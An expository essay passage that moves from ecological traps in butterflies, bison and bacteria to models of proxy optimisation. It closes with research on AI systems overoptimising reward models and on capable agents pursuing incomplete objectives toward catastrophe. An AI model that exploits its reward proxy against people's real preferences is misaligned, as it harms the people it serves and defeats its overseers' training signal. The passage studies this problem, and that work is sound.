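Ranching brought an alternative, narrow-leaved plantain (*Plantago lanceolata*), which came to the United States in European hay and probably reached Nevada more than a century ago, according to the University of Plymouth, where both biologists worked. Plantain stays green throughout the caterpillars' season, so they no longer starved, though they grew about 18% more slowly on it. The researchers induced females to lay on randomly chosen plants of both kinds and followed the eggs. In 1982, 24% of the young on plantain survived to the second caterpillar stage, compared with 4% on *Collinsia*. The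 advantage existed from the start, since caterpillars from a population that had never encountered plantain survived on it just as well as the local ones.

The butterflies' preferences then changed. To test a female, the researchers placed her on each plant in turn and moved her before she could lay. They counted a plant as accepted if she curled her abdomen and extended her egg-laying organ. If she accepted one plant and afterward refused the other, they recorded a preference for the first. About 7% of females preferred plantain in 1982, and around half did by 1990. In 2005 and 2007, every female tested preferred it, and by 2007 every caterpillar the researchers found in the meadow was on plantain. The change was genetic. Preference in this population was about 90% heritable, and among offspring raised in the laboratory on *Collinsia*, those of butterflies caught in 1990 favored plantain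 more than those of butterflies caught in 1983.

People can change how they use land faster than butterflies can evolve. Singer, Parmesan and their colleague Chris Thomas had seen the danger in 1993, when the switch was half complete. They wrote that by adapting to what people did with the land, "the insects risk becoming dependent on continuation of the same practices".

In late 2005, after the owner, Harry Schneider, died, his family sold the meadow and the cattle left. By March 2007, grass surrounded 96% of the plantains, and caterpillars that needed to bask on warm, bare ground were wandering through dense vegetation. Later measurements showed that the places where females lay eggs were 13.4°C warmer than the surrounding air on open plantains but only 6.0°C warmer on overgrown ones. The researchers searched the meadow in 2008, 2009, 2010 and 2012 and found no butterflies, caterpillars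 or eggs.

Nobody observed the cold killing the caterpillars. The timing fits, but the evidence comes from a single meadow, and Singer and Parmesan infer the cause from similar cases, such as the large blue butterfly in Britain, which died out after rabbits became scarce and the turf grew long. The grass may also have harmed the caterpillars in other ways. Butterfly caterpillars tend to suffer more from predators in lush vegetation, and the grass hid the plantains from females looking for a place to lay eggs and from caterpillars looking for food.

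The meadow was unsuitable for only a short time. By 2008, the burst of grass had used up the leftover nutrients, and only 19% of the plantains were overgrown. The butterflies that depended on the plantains were already gone from the meadow when the plants became usable again.

Their old food plant, *Collinsia*, had been available all along. It grew mostly in the dry sagebrush at the meadow's edge, where the grass did not spread, and even in 2007 only about a tenth of it was overgrown. Singer and Parmesan think the population would probably have survived if some of its members had still been laying eggs on it.

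Unlike the beetle and the mayfly, the butterflies that chose plantain had not misjudged it. In the earlier notation, *Q* was higher for plantain than for *Collinsia* from the start, and *A* caught up only slowly. A biologist who applied the two-part test to plantain in the 1980s would have found no trap, because the females that preferred it were choosing the plant on which their young survived better. Singer and Parmesan say the case fits no published definition of an ecological or evolutionary trap. The University of Plymouth calls it an eco-evolutionary trap, which forms when a species adapts successfully to a new resource that is later withdrawn. After the cattle left, the butterflies were probably in an ordinary trap as well, since they still preferred plantain although *Collinsia* had become the better choice. But that lasted only a season or two, and by then none of them still had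 the old preference, so selection could not favor it.

Keeping to the old plant would also have been risky. In January 1988 the temperature in a nearby town fell to −25°C, with no snow to insulate the ground, and the population shrank to one small, sheltered slope where no *Collinsia* grew. Plantain may have saved the butterflies that year. Singer and Parmesan can't be sure, because the survivors might have fed on *Collinsia* as caterpillars and moved to the slope only as adults, to drink nectar.

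In 2014 the two biologists returned to confirm that the butterfly was still absent, but they found nine webs of young caterpillars, all on *Collinsia*. In *A poison'd chalice tale*, Singer recalls that the discovery seemed to ruin the ending of their paper. The nearest known population of the same subspecies was almost 38 kilometers away, and a related subspecies had spread no more than 4.5 kilometers in ten years. A wildfire near that population in 2012 had made the *Collinsia* there larger and longer-lived, and the butterflies had multiplied, so some of them may have reached the meadow. The newcomers had the old diet and plantain was still growing in the meadow, so the whole sequence could happen again.

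### The same butterfly with a fallback

Singer has recorded six such changes of diet in fifty years of work on Edith's checkerspot. Another of them began much like the switch at Schneider's Meadow but ended less badly. Loggers began cutting clearings in the forest at Rabbit Meadow in California in about 1967. The cutting killed the butterflies' usual food there, *Pedicularis*, a plant that lives partly off conifer roots. The loggers' fires fertilized another species of *Collinsia*, which made it live longer. Singer and Parmesan (2019), in *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*, report that butterflies colonized the clearings and flourished on the new plant.

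The butterflies were not well suited to *Collinsia*. They searched for it inefficiently, laid their eggs too low on it, and preferred withering plants to fresh ones. The clearings were an undervalued resource for them, because many left for the forest, where *Pedicularis* still grew, even though most of those would have had more surviving young by staying.

After about twenty years the populations in the clearings died out, and by 2002 the butterflies had abandoned *Collinsia*. The local population as a whole survived because its members in the uncut forest had never stopped using *Pedicularis*. These forest butterflies had also recolonized the clearings after a frost in June 1992 wiped out the butterflies there. The butterflies' poor fit with their new food kept some of them on the old one. Those at Schneider's Meadow adapted more completely and had no such fallback.

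The two cases differ in many ways besides the fallback, including the plants, the size of the area and the reason the new food failed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it is consistent with Singer and Parmesan's reasoning about the *Collinsia* in the sagebrush.

### Bison that follow one another

The checkerspots' preference spread by inheritance and took more than twenty generations to reach every female. Social learning can spread a preference within a single generation, and many human habits spread this way.

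A herd of plains bison lives in and around Prince Albert National Park in Saskatchewan, Canada. Hunting is banned in the park, but farmers outside it may shoot bison on their land. Santa Fe Institute's *Mortal munchies* describes how Marie Sigaud of Laval University and her colleagues tracked 49 collared females and visited the places where bison had fed and died. Over nine years, the herd went from avoiding farmland to seeking it out. A bison was more likely to visit a field for the first time when following others that already knew the way.

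Bison groups split up and re-form often, so a few animals that knew about the fields could lead many others to them. The researchers modeled this knowledge as a disease spreading from bison that had it to bison that did not. They concluded that hunting on farmland raised annual adult mortality by 12%, and that bison following one another to the fields contributed to the loss of about half the herd in less than a decade. John Fryxell, one of the researchers, said in the University of Guelph's *Roaming Bison Get Caught in Crossfire* (2017) that wolves often take the young, the old and the sick, whereas the farmers were shooting healthy adults.

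Bison that followed their group into fields of alfalfa and timothy hay found rich grazing but learned nothing about the hunters. The way the knowledge spread may have made this worse, because a bison shot in a field never leads others back to it, and the only guides are animals that fed there safely. *Fitness trade-offs of group formation and movement by Thomson's gazelles* draws the general lesson that a group's skill at finding new feeding grounds becomes a liability when people have made those places dangerous in ways the group can't detect.

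The decline had other causes besides copying. Parks Canada's *Sturgeon River plains bison herd* dates its start to a 2008 anthrax outbreak that killed an estimated 60 of the herd's more than 450 animals. Numbers kept falling as hunting outside the park increased, and hunters often chose females of breeding age. The herd now has about 120 animals. The population figures alone can't show how many of the later losses would have occurred if each bison had found the fields for itself.

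### Traps that people set on purpose

Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing describe how pest controllers deliberately use the same principles. An ordinary baited cage is an evolutionary trap only if animals prefer it to the other resources around them.

A campaign in the Galápagos Islands removed more than 230,000 feral goats from three islands, partly by using "Judas goats", captured females that workers fitted with radio collars and released. Goats are sociable, so each female soon found a group, and hunters followed her signal and shot her companions. In the terms used for habitats, this was an equal-preference trap, because wild goats accepted her as readily as any other goat even though her company was now deadly. To draw out the last wary males, the workers sterilized some of the females and gave them hormone implants that kept them in heat. These "Mata Hari" goats attracted males more than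 wild females did, which made the trap severe.

The campaign is less convincing as evidence that traps can destroy a large population, because hunters had already removed 84% of the goats from the ground and another 15% from the air. The traps were used for roughly the last 1%, which earlier campaigns had failed to find. The traps had an advantage because the survivors came to them, however few and scattered the goats were.

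Plants can also serve as traps. To protect maize from stem-boring moths in Africa, researchers identified the scents that the moths use to find a place to lay eggs. They then looked for plants that gave off as many of these scents as possible but on which the caterpillars would grow badly. Farmers can surround their maize with these plants. Chemists have produced the opposite error in mosquitoes, making them undervalue a good resource. Females follow exhaled carbon dioxide to find people, and certain chemicals overstimulate the nerve cells that detect it, so the mosquitoes miss people nearby.

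Much of Robertson and colleagues' advice is about preventing animals from escaping a trap. Animals can learn to avoid a trap, and selection favors those that do, although it may be slow. Red-legged frogs in North America took 70 years to evolve avoidance of an introduced bullfrog that harmed their tadpoles. The researchers therefore recommend luring pests with several cues at once, so that ignoring one is not enough to escape. They also suggest varying the cues between times and places, covering as much of the animals' range as possible, and exploiting behavior so closely tied to survival or mating that it cannot change much.

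If insects begin to avoid a pest controller's lure, the controller can switch to another, whereas nobody adjusts an accidental trap like the asphalt road in response. Where some people profit from others' choices, a society may contain traps that can be adjusted in this way, and learning to recognize one cue would then give only temporary protection.

### What animal studies cannot show about a global population

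All of these findings depend on comparisons. Kriska and colleagues compared plastic with cloth on the same road on the same evening. Singer and Parmesan compared two plants in one meadow, and also had other populations that had never encountered plantain. Humanity as a whole has no second population to compare with, and differences between countries can substitute for an experiment only while those differences last. If every country took the same course, nobody could measure how people fared on a different one, and even a very strong preference for that course would not be evidence that it was the best available.

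It is also hard to infer from these cases how much a civilization would lose. The traps at Schneider's Meadow and in the Negev destroyed local populations, but each species survived elsewhere. The plantain never endangered Edith's checkerspot as a species, and its return to the meadow depended on butterflies from a place the cattle had not affected. If a single worldwide population died out, no other population could replace it. Singer told the University of Plymouth that whole species could go extinct "when human activities are synchronised across wide areas". This is a reasonable extrapolation from what he saw in Nevada, but he has not observed such an extinction.

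The animal cases also don't show how quickly people would change. The checkerspots took at least 23 generations to go from a small minority preferring plantain to all of them preferring it, while the bison changed their habits in nine years. Twenty-three human generations would take more than five centuries. Human habits can also spread by copying, but people can keep written records of what happened to those who didn't return.

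The biologists studied these traps from outside. Singer and Parmesan could warn of the butterflies' dependence twelve years before the cattle left because they could compare the two plants without relying on either, and because they knew that a ranch can change hands. People making the same forecast about their own civilization have to do it from inside, partly using the cues whose reliability is in question.

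## Models of when a trap drives a population extinct

Biologists have seen very few trapped populations die out, so the view that traps cause extinctions rests almost entirely on simulations, as Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge. Simulations can show which conditions lead to extinction, but not how often it happens in nature. A made-up example with round numbers illustrates most of the reasoning.

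### An invented population

In a hypothetical species, an animal in good habitat leaves 1.2 successors on average and an animal in a trap leaves 0.7. All the animals prefer the trap, but it has room for only 300, so the rest settle in the good habitat, which has plenty of space.

| Animals now | Share in the trap | Next generation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 210 + 840 = 1,050 | +5% |
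| 750 | 40% | 210 + 540 = 750 | none |
| 600 | 50% | 210 + 360 = 570 | −5% |
| 300 | 100% | 210 + 0 = 210 | −30% |

Each animal in the trap reduces the population by 0.3, and each one in good habitat increases it by 0.2. Three animals in good habitat therefore make up for two in the trap, and the population holds steady when 40% of its members are trapped. In general, if each animal in good habitat leaves *g* successors and each one in the trap leaves *t*, the population can persist with a trapped share of up to (*g* − 1)/(*g* − *t*).

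A trap can go unnoticed in a large population. At 1,000 animals, the trap is as bad for each occupant as it is at 300, yet the population still grows by 5%. Without the trap it would grow by 20%, but an observer who only counted animals could not detect the difference.

Below 750 animals, decline leads to further decline. The animals fill the trap first, so as their numbers fall, the good habitat empties and the share in the trap rises. This is an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse because there are fewer of them. The familiar causes are trouble finding a mate and having fewer companions to watch for predators. In this example, individuals do worse because reduced competition lets a larger share of them settle in the trap, the habitat they prefer.

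Suppose now that a hard winter hits the population of 1,000. The population recovers if the winter kills 200 animals, but eventually goes extinct if it kills 300. The 700 survivors lose only ten animals in the next generation and take twelve generations to fall to about 300. After that, they lose 30% every generation. The good habitat does not deteriorate during the decline and could have supported all of them.

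### Decline that starts somewhere else

Delibes, Gaona and Ferreras (2001), in *Effects of an Attractive Sink Leading into Maladaptive Habitat Selection*, explored a similar situation by computer. A sink is a habitat where deaths exceed births, so its population lasts only while newcomers arrive from a source, where births exceed deaths. Hunting or pollution can turn rich habitat into a sink without changing anything the animals notice, so they may prefer it to the source. Most earlier work had treated sinks as poor habitat that animals avoid if they can.

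In the model, source and sink together have room for 100 breeding adults. At each step some animals die, and the surviving young fill the vacancies, starting with the habitat they prefer. Any young that find no place die. When the animals avoided the sink, the population never died out unless the whole landscape was sink. When they preferred the sink, and numbers grew by 10% per step in the source and fell by 10% in the sink, a full population began to decline once the sink made up half of the habitat. With a 30% loss in the sink, the threshold was a quarter. The formula above gives the same two thresholds. If the source was only a quarter full at the outset, the 50% threshold fell to 23%.

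The most troubling result is that the sink population can grow while the source declines. In one run, the sink made up 52% of the habitat and both habitats began half full. The source emptied, but numbers in the sink rose for a time because it was absorbing the source's young. A biologist counting animals in the sink would have reported growth. This is masking, in which distance, delay or compensation elsewhere hides a course's harms from those who could correct it. Delibes and colleagues cite marshes where waterfowl die from swallowing lead shot. A manager could easily mistake the stable marsh population for the source and the shrinking one elsewhere for the sink, and so protect the wrong place.

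The threshold in this model is sharp partly because the animals' preference is absolute. Delibes and colleagues expected a partial preference to give a smoother decline.

### Old preferences in a changed landscape

Delibes and colleagues began with a trap already in place, whereas Kokko and Sutherland (2001), in *Ecological traps in changing environments*, began with 1,000 birds that chose well between two habitats, A and B. The model then lowers the quality of A, the better habitat. Each habitat has better and worse territories, and each bird takes the vacant territory it ranks highest. After the change, the birds still rank A as they did before.

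When the quality of A fell by 32%, the population could settle at either of two levels. At the higher level, crowding pushed enough birds into B to keep the average brood healthy. At the much lower level, nearly every bird could find a territory in A. In one simulated history, the population recovered from its first bad year, but the second dropped it to the lower level, and two more bad years drove it extinct.

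Kokko and Sutherland then ran each case 100 times over 200 breeding seasons, with a 3% chance each year of a catastrophe that halved survival. When A lost 35% of its quality, more than half of the populations with the old preferences died out. When it lost 40%, about 90% did. Populations that immediately switched to preferring the better habitat never died out, and typically held 400 to 600 birds. The landscape and the catastrophes were the same in both cases, so the difference was due to preference.

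### Spoiled habitats and new lures

A trap can arise because a good option gets worse or because a bad one becomes attractive. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, compared the two cases using birth and death rates typical of migratory birds. In the best habitat, 60% of adults survive the year, and each has 1.57 young on average, of which 30% survive. The population therefore multiplies by 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.57, or about 1.07, each year. The multiplier is 1.02 in moderate habitat and 0.83 in the trap.

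Fletcher and colleagues use the term degradation trap for cases where the best habitat becomes the trap and the birds go on preferring it. In a novel habitat trap, land that was useless to the birds comes to resemble the best habitat, which is still there. The beetle's bottle is closer to a novel habitat trap, since fertile females were still available. The researchers simulated 20 years before each change and 100 years after it.

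Degradation traps caused more extinctions, and the formula from the invented example suggests why. A population whose other members have only moderate habitat can survive with up to about 11% of its members in the trap, whereas one whose other members are all in the best habitat can survive with up to 29%. When the researchers adjusted the trap's quality to make the landscape as a whole equally good in both scenarios, the difference between the two kinds of trap shrank greatly but did not disappear. Most of the danger of a degradation trap therefore seems to come from losing the best habitat rather than from how the trap arose.

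Many of the simulated populations survived without losing their bad preference, particularly in novel habitat traps. By contrast, *When good animals love bad habitats* (Battin, 2004) reported that the theory of the time predicted a trap would usually drive a local population extinct. Fletcher and colleagues think their result helps explain why so many species persist in landscapes that people have transformed. But the traps consistently made populations smaller, which leaves them more vulnerable to bad luck. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) modeled a network of linked populations and found that traps did the most harm when they were common and highly attractive and greatly reduced fitness. The same factors set the threshold in a single population.

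### Evolutionary suicide

In all of these models, natural selection works against the trap because animals that prefer the good habitat leave more young. But selection can also destroy a population. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, use the term "evolutionary suicide" for evolution that leaves a once viable population unable to survive.

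Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, illustrate it with animals that harvest a living resource. Suppose a rare new type appears that harvests with intensity *s*. Its numbers grow at the rate

*r* = *esN* − *m* − *kC*,

where *N* is the amount of the resource, *C* is the number of consumers already present, *e* is the efficiency with which food becomes offspring, *m* is the ordinary death rate and *k* measures the extra deaths from competition. While the new type is rare it has no noticeable effect on *N* or *C*, so a higher *s* always means faster growth. Harder harvesting therefore spreads. Once it is common, *N* is lower for everyone, which gives the next, still greedier type the same advantage over its neighbors. The resource in this model reproduces poorly when it is scarce, so beyond some intensity it cannot replace what the consumers take.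 It collapses and they starve.

Evolutionary suicide requires a discontinuous transition, in which the population drops to zero from a substantial size. If the population instead shrank smoothly to zero, the type that finally could not survive would have to spread through an almost empty environment, where it would already be failing. Gradual change in a trait can therefore end in abrupt extinction, with no long period of small numbers as a warning.

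Selection can destroy a population even while steadily maximizing a single measure of fitness. Parvinen and Dieckmann show this by removing the direct competition between consumers from their model (setting *k* to zero). In this version, the population's numbers swing widely before the collapse, which gives some warning. *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* makes the general point that even when evolution optimizes something, it need not make the population more viable. A civilization that improves year after year by its chosen measure could be in the same position, unless the measure includes its own survival.

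The harvesters, like the fishing crews, are in a social trap rather than an evolutionary one, but in their case selection increases the harvest without anyone deciding to take more.

Caution, like greed, can drive a population extinct. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) describe a model by Matsuda and Abrams in which the number of predators is fixed and each can eat only a limited number of prey. When prey are scarce, each is more likely to be eaten, so selection favors those that hide more and feed less. These prey have fewer young, which leaves the survivors at still greater risk, and the population can become so cautious that it has too few young to replace itself.

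### Bacteria that poison themselves

A population can also ruin its surroundings within a day. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium containing 1% glucose. As the bacteria fed, they released acids that lowered the medium's pH from neutral to about 4, which is too acidic for them to survive. The population grew, then abruptly began to die, and after 24 hours the researchers found no living cells.

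They confirmed the cause by adding a buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity. A little buffer delayed the deaths, and enough prevented them. With a moderate amount, cultures that started sparse survived, while those that started dense died. This is the reverse of an Allee effect, since each additional bacterium harmed the rest. When the researchers moved a hundredth of such a culture to fresh medium every day, its numbers swung up and down, because a dense population poisoned the medium and left few cells to start the next day's culture.

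Some treatments that normally harm bacteria saved these. They survived when given less sugar or moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, because they grew more slowly and produced less acid. Ratzke and colleagues also screened 119 soil strains, picked out the twenty or so that changed the acidity most, and found that roughly a quarter of these killed themselves in the same way. The outcome depends on whether a species grows well in the conditions it creates. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* describes two bacteria that both make their medium more alkaline. One thrives in alkaline conditions and needs a minimum number of cells to get started, while the other prefers acid and can drive itself extinct.

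The experiment is strong evidence that a thriving population can destroy itself without an outside shock. It is weaker evidence for evolutionary suicide, because the researchers did not observe the harmful trait evolving. They suggest that it evolved in the past, since a cell that uses glucose quickly gains an advantage over slower neighbors even if the whole culture later dies. The bacteria are not in an evolutionary trap, because they had no better option available in the experiment.

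### Evolutionary rescue

A population that is shrinking in a trap may survive if a better preference spreads through it before it dies out. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue.

Suppose that the trap has room for all 300 animals in the invented population, but 1% of them prefer the good habitat, and offspring always share their parent's preference. The group of three that prefers the good habitat grows by 20% each generation, while the group of 297 shrinks by 30%. The total falls for ten generations, to about 27, before it starts to rise. If 10% have the better preference at the start, the total never drops below 120 and begins to recover after five generations. Both populations survive in this calculation, but one bad winter could easily kill the 27 animals left in the first. If no animal has the better preference, as with the checkerspots by 2005, selection can't make it more common.

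Evolution is more likely to rescue a population when the population is large, the trap is mild and the animals already differ in what they prefer. Kokko and Sutherland found that the amount of inherited variation often decided the outcome. When there was plenty, selection brought the simulated birds close to the best possible numbers. With half as much, most populations either died out or became stuck at very low numbers under the harsher conditions. Selection also worked better in short-lived birds, which have more generations in the same time.

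How accurately offspring inherit a preference matters too. Fletcher and colleagues tracked it with the Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary genetics:

average *w* × change in average *g* = Cov(*w*, *g*) + E(*w*Δ*g*).

Here *w* is an animal's fitness and *g* is the strength of its preference for the habitat that was originally best. The covariance term measures selection, and is positive when animals with a stronger preference leave more offspring. The last term measures how far offspring differ from their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. In a degradation trap the covariance turns negative, because the habitat that was originally best is now the worst. In the simulations, extinction became more likely as inheritance became more exact, because moderate copying errors produced the variety of preferences that selection needed.

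Animals can also change their preferences within a lifetime. In Kokko and Sutherland's model, some birds switched habitat after a failed brood. This helped long-lived species more, since only about 20% of their breeders were beginners in any year, against half in short-lived species. But some traps kill or sterilize animals at the first encounter. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that animals cannot learn to avoid a trap if they get only one chance in their lives to respond to it.

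The rule that did best was to prefer the kind of habitat one was born in, which is simpler than either learning or selection. Birds that followed it never died out in the simulations, and if the preference was mild, their numbers were almost the same as those of birds with perfect knowledge. A bird's birth is evidence that its birthplace can produce young. If a few birds end up in the better habitat by accident, they raise more chicks, and those chicks prefer it. *Trapped by habitat choice* similarly argues that a trap is less stable when animals acquire their preference from where they grew up than when they inherit it genetically.

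### Which assumptions fail for people

The theory is simplified even for animals. Stojanovic, Webb and colleagues object in *Extending ecological trap theory to account for mobile animals in dynamic environments* that it treats traps as permanent and inescapable, which does not suit nomadic species that follow the richest patches. More of the assumptions fail for people, and some of those failures make the traps worse.

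The simulated birds can respond to a trap only after broods have failed, whereas people can act on a forecast. In the invented example, they could leave the trap while the population was still losing ten members a generation. Foresight would help the harvesters less, because anyone who held back alone would still lose out. TheScienceBreaker's *Consumed to death*, a popular account of the bacterial experiment, compares the microbes to people who pollute even though they know the consequences will be bad.

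Genetic rescue is far too slow to save a civilization. In *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution*, Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018) convert results from laboratory yeast and bacteria into human generations of 30 years. They estimate, admittedly crudely, that a beneficial mutation would take 9,000 to 75,000 years to spread through a human population. Languages and customs change much faster because people copy them from one another.

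However, copying can keep a preference spreading no matter how badly it serves those who hold it. In the models, a preference spreads in proportion to the successors its holders leave, which is why the birthplace rule works so well. But a person may imitate someone rich or famous who has no children and is unhappy. The bison had a version of this problem, and so do some reef fish. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports that young reef fish settle on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, when adults of their species are already there.

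People also change their environment on purpose. They can improve a bad option, as the researchers did when they added buffer to the medium, or enlarge it. If the trap in the invented example had room for 500 instead of 300, the threshold would rise from 750 animals to 1,250, and the population of 1,000 that had been growing by 5% would shrink by 5%. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir think that farming, cities and modern warfare "could plausibly lead to ecological suicide", although the bacterial result supports this only by analogy. Many human choices also have no limit on room. A territory holds only one pair of birds, but any number of people can take up the same habit, so crowding doesn't push latecomers toward something better.

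Finally, the models track the number of animals, which can show whether a population survives but not how well its members live. Fletcher and colleagues distinguished populations that escaped the trap from those that persisted, meaning they survived but kept their bad preference. If the standard is well-being, a civilization that persisted in this way could still be trapped.

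## Models of pursuing a proxy for what people value

In most of the models above, something outside the animals spoiled a good habitat or made a bad one attractive. A civilization can also make a cue unreliable through its own actions. It may choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it wants, and pursue it so effectively that the proxy stops being a good guide.

### How a good proxy goes bad

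Suppose a society splits ten units of work between two goods, *a* and *b*. People want both, but each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before, so the true value of a split is √*a* + √*b*. Only *a* is easy to measure, so the planners use *a* alone as their proxy.

| *a* (the proxy) | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

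The proxy works well at first because people have little *a* and plenty of *b*, so moving a unit from *b* to *a* makes them better off. Once the split is even, every further unit moved does harm, although the planners' figures keep rising at the same rate. By *a* = 8 the whole gain has disappeared. The last unit makes people worse off by 0.84, more than three times the gain from the first three units.

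Planners who could move only three units would have left this society at its best, while more capable planners with the same proxy leave it worse off than at the start. Up to *a* = 5, every rise in the proxy came with a rise in true value, so the planners' early success could not have warned them and is no evidence that later gains are real. In the notation used for animals, *a* = 10 is a severe trap because it has the highest attractiveness but a lower quality than *a* = 5, which was available all along.

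### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any measure that becomes less useful because someone is pursuing it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

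The regressional variant occurs whenever a measure contains random error. Choosing the highest scores selects for lucky errors as well as real merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If merit and error both follow bell curves of the same width, a candidate who scores ten points above average is on average only five points better. This does no damage, because candidates with higher scores are still better on average.

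In the extremal variant, the measure correlates with the goal over the range that people have observed, but not beyond it. Wind speed, for example, has one relation to height near the ground and another above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate, because behavior can change sharply "with little or no warning". The planners' example belongs here, and the beetle's bottle probably does too, if the glass is like an exaggerated female.

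In the causal variant, acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. If a company builds many windmills where it measured strong wind, the windmills themselves may slow the wind. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. Similarly, the land managers who planted extra shrubs changed the cue without improving the site.

Finally, in the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to kill for the reward. The pest controllers who sent out Judas goats similarly exploited a cue. Manheim and Garrabrant note that several variants often occur together. They also note that the variants matter more when a proxy is pursued with more power, and so think the variants are especially important for AI.

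### The cost of leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, adding more goods to the proxy protects the planners only if they add every good that people value.

In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and prefers more of each. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of the features, and it improves the world by that proxy for as long as it can. Resources are limited, so past some point it can raise one feature only by lowering another. The theorem is that, whatever level of well-being one names, the robot eventually pushes the person below it. This holds for every choice of included features and every method of optimization, provided that two conditions hold:

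1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the states that are feasible and worth at least *u* form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.
2. At least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the first condition. The second condition limits the damage in the planners' example, because *b* cannot fall below zero and so true value cannot fall below 3.16. The first condition fails if people regard the goods as perfect substitutes. If true value were *a* + *b*, the planners could turn all of *b* into *a* without loss. The theorem therefore applies to an incomplete measure only where people need some of each good and can lose a great deal of what the measure omits.

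Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the pursuit of a proxy with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the proxy included only revenue and engagement, true value rose, leveled off and then fell below where it started. The same happened with every other pair. If none of the four can drop below zero, a system that counts only two of them ends with a true value of about 14, whereas an even split among all four would give 20.

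They also prove that some remedies work. If the robot holds every feature the proxy omits fixed while it improves the rest, each gain by the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange, because nobody has a full list of what the robot must leave alone. Alternatively, people could keep updating the proxy to include the features that matter most to them at the time. In the planners' example, a little more *a* is worth twice as much as a little more *b* when *a* = 2, and the same when *a* = 5. Planners who compared these values after each unit would stop at *a* = 5, while planners who compared them only after eight units would already be at *a* = 10.

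The guarantee for regular revision holds only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people respond. If there were no limit on waste, the robot could destroy much of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies works better than either alone. If people keep revising the proxy and the robot leaves all features outside it unchanged, the world converges to the best feasible state. All these results assume that people know how much they value each feature when they revise the proxy, but no society knows this about itself.

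### How much pressure a proxy can bear

AI developers face the same problem when they train language models on human preferences. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for what people would prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this goes on. They used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that they always knew the true score. It rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For training by reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in true score with

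*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before, and α and β depend on the reward model. By this formula, the gain is gone entirely once *d* is about 2.7 times its best value. Penalizing the model for moving away did not measurably improve the true score it reached at a given distance. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same curve fitted training methods that use no separate reward model.

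Those studies left open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of *N* answers beats the average by about √(2 log *N*) standard deviations, and choosing it requires a divergence *K* of roughly log *N*. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so they cannot support a better choice than the best of those answers. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimization has no more information about people's preferences to use and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

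Logarithms grow very slowly. By this rule, doubling the achievable gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with three sizes of proxy model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. As in the earlier work, a larger AI model, the gold model, stood in for people. The best true score followed √log *M* closely, even when the researchers made about a third of the preference labels wrong. For the smallest proxy model, log *M* fitted almost as well (an *R*² of 0.990 against 0.992), so that experiment barely distinguishes the two formulas, but it clearly rules out gains proportional to the amount of data.

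*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behavior is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. The paper gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. An incompetent agent could hardly get a change accepted, let alone cause serious harm.

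Falling short of the best possible outcome is not necessarily bad, so catastrophe needs a definition. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy compare an agent's performance with how things would go if nobody deployed it, and with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is usually far worse. Performance is catastrophic to the extent that it falls from the first toward the second, undoing what people had already achieved. A robot that knocks over a vase does only a little harm on this scale.

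With *a* = 7, the planners' society has a true value of 4.38, up from 4.24 at the start but below the best available. It meets the definition of a trap because it passed over a better option, yet its people are better off than if the planners had done nothing.

### When the optimizer can change what people want

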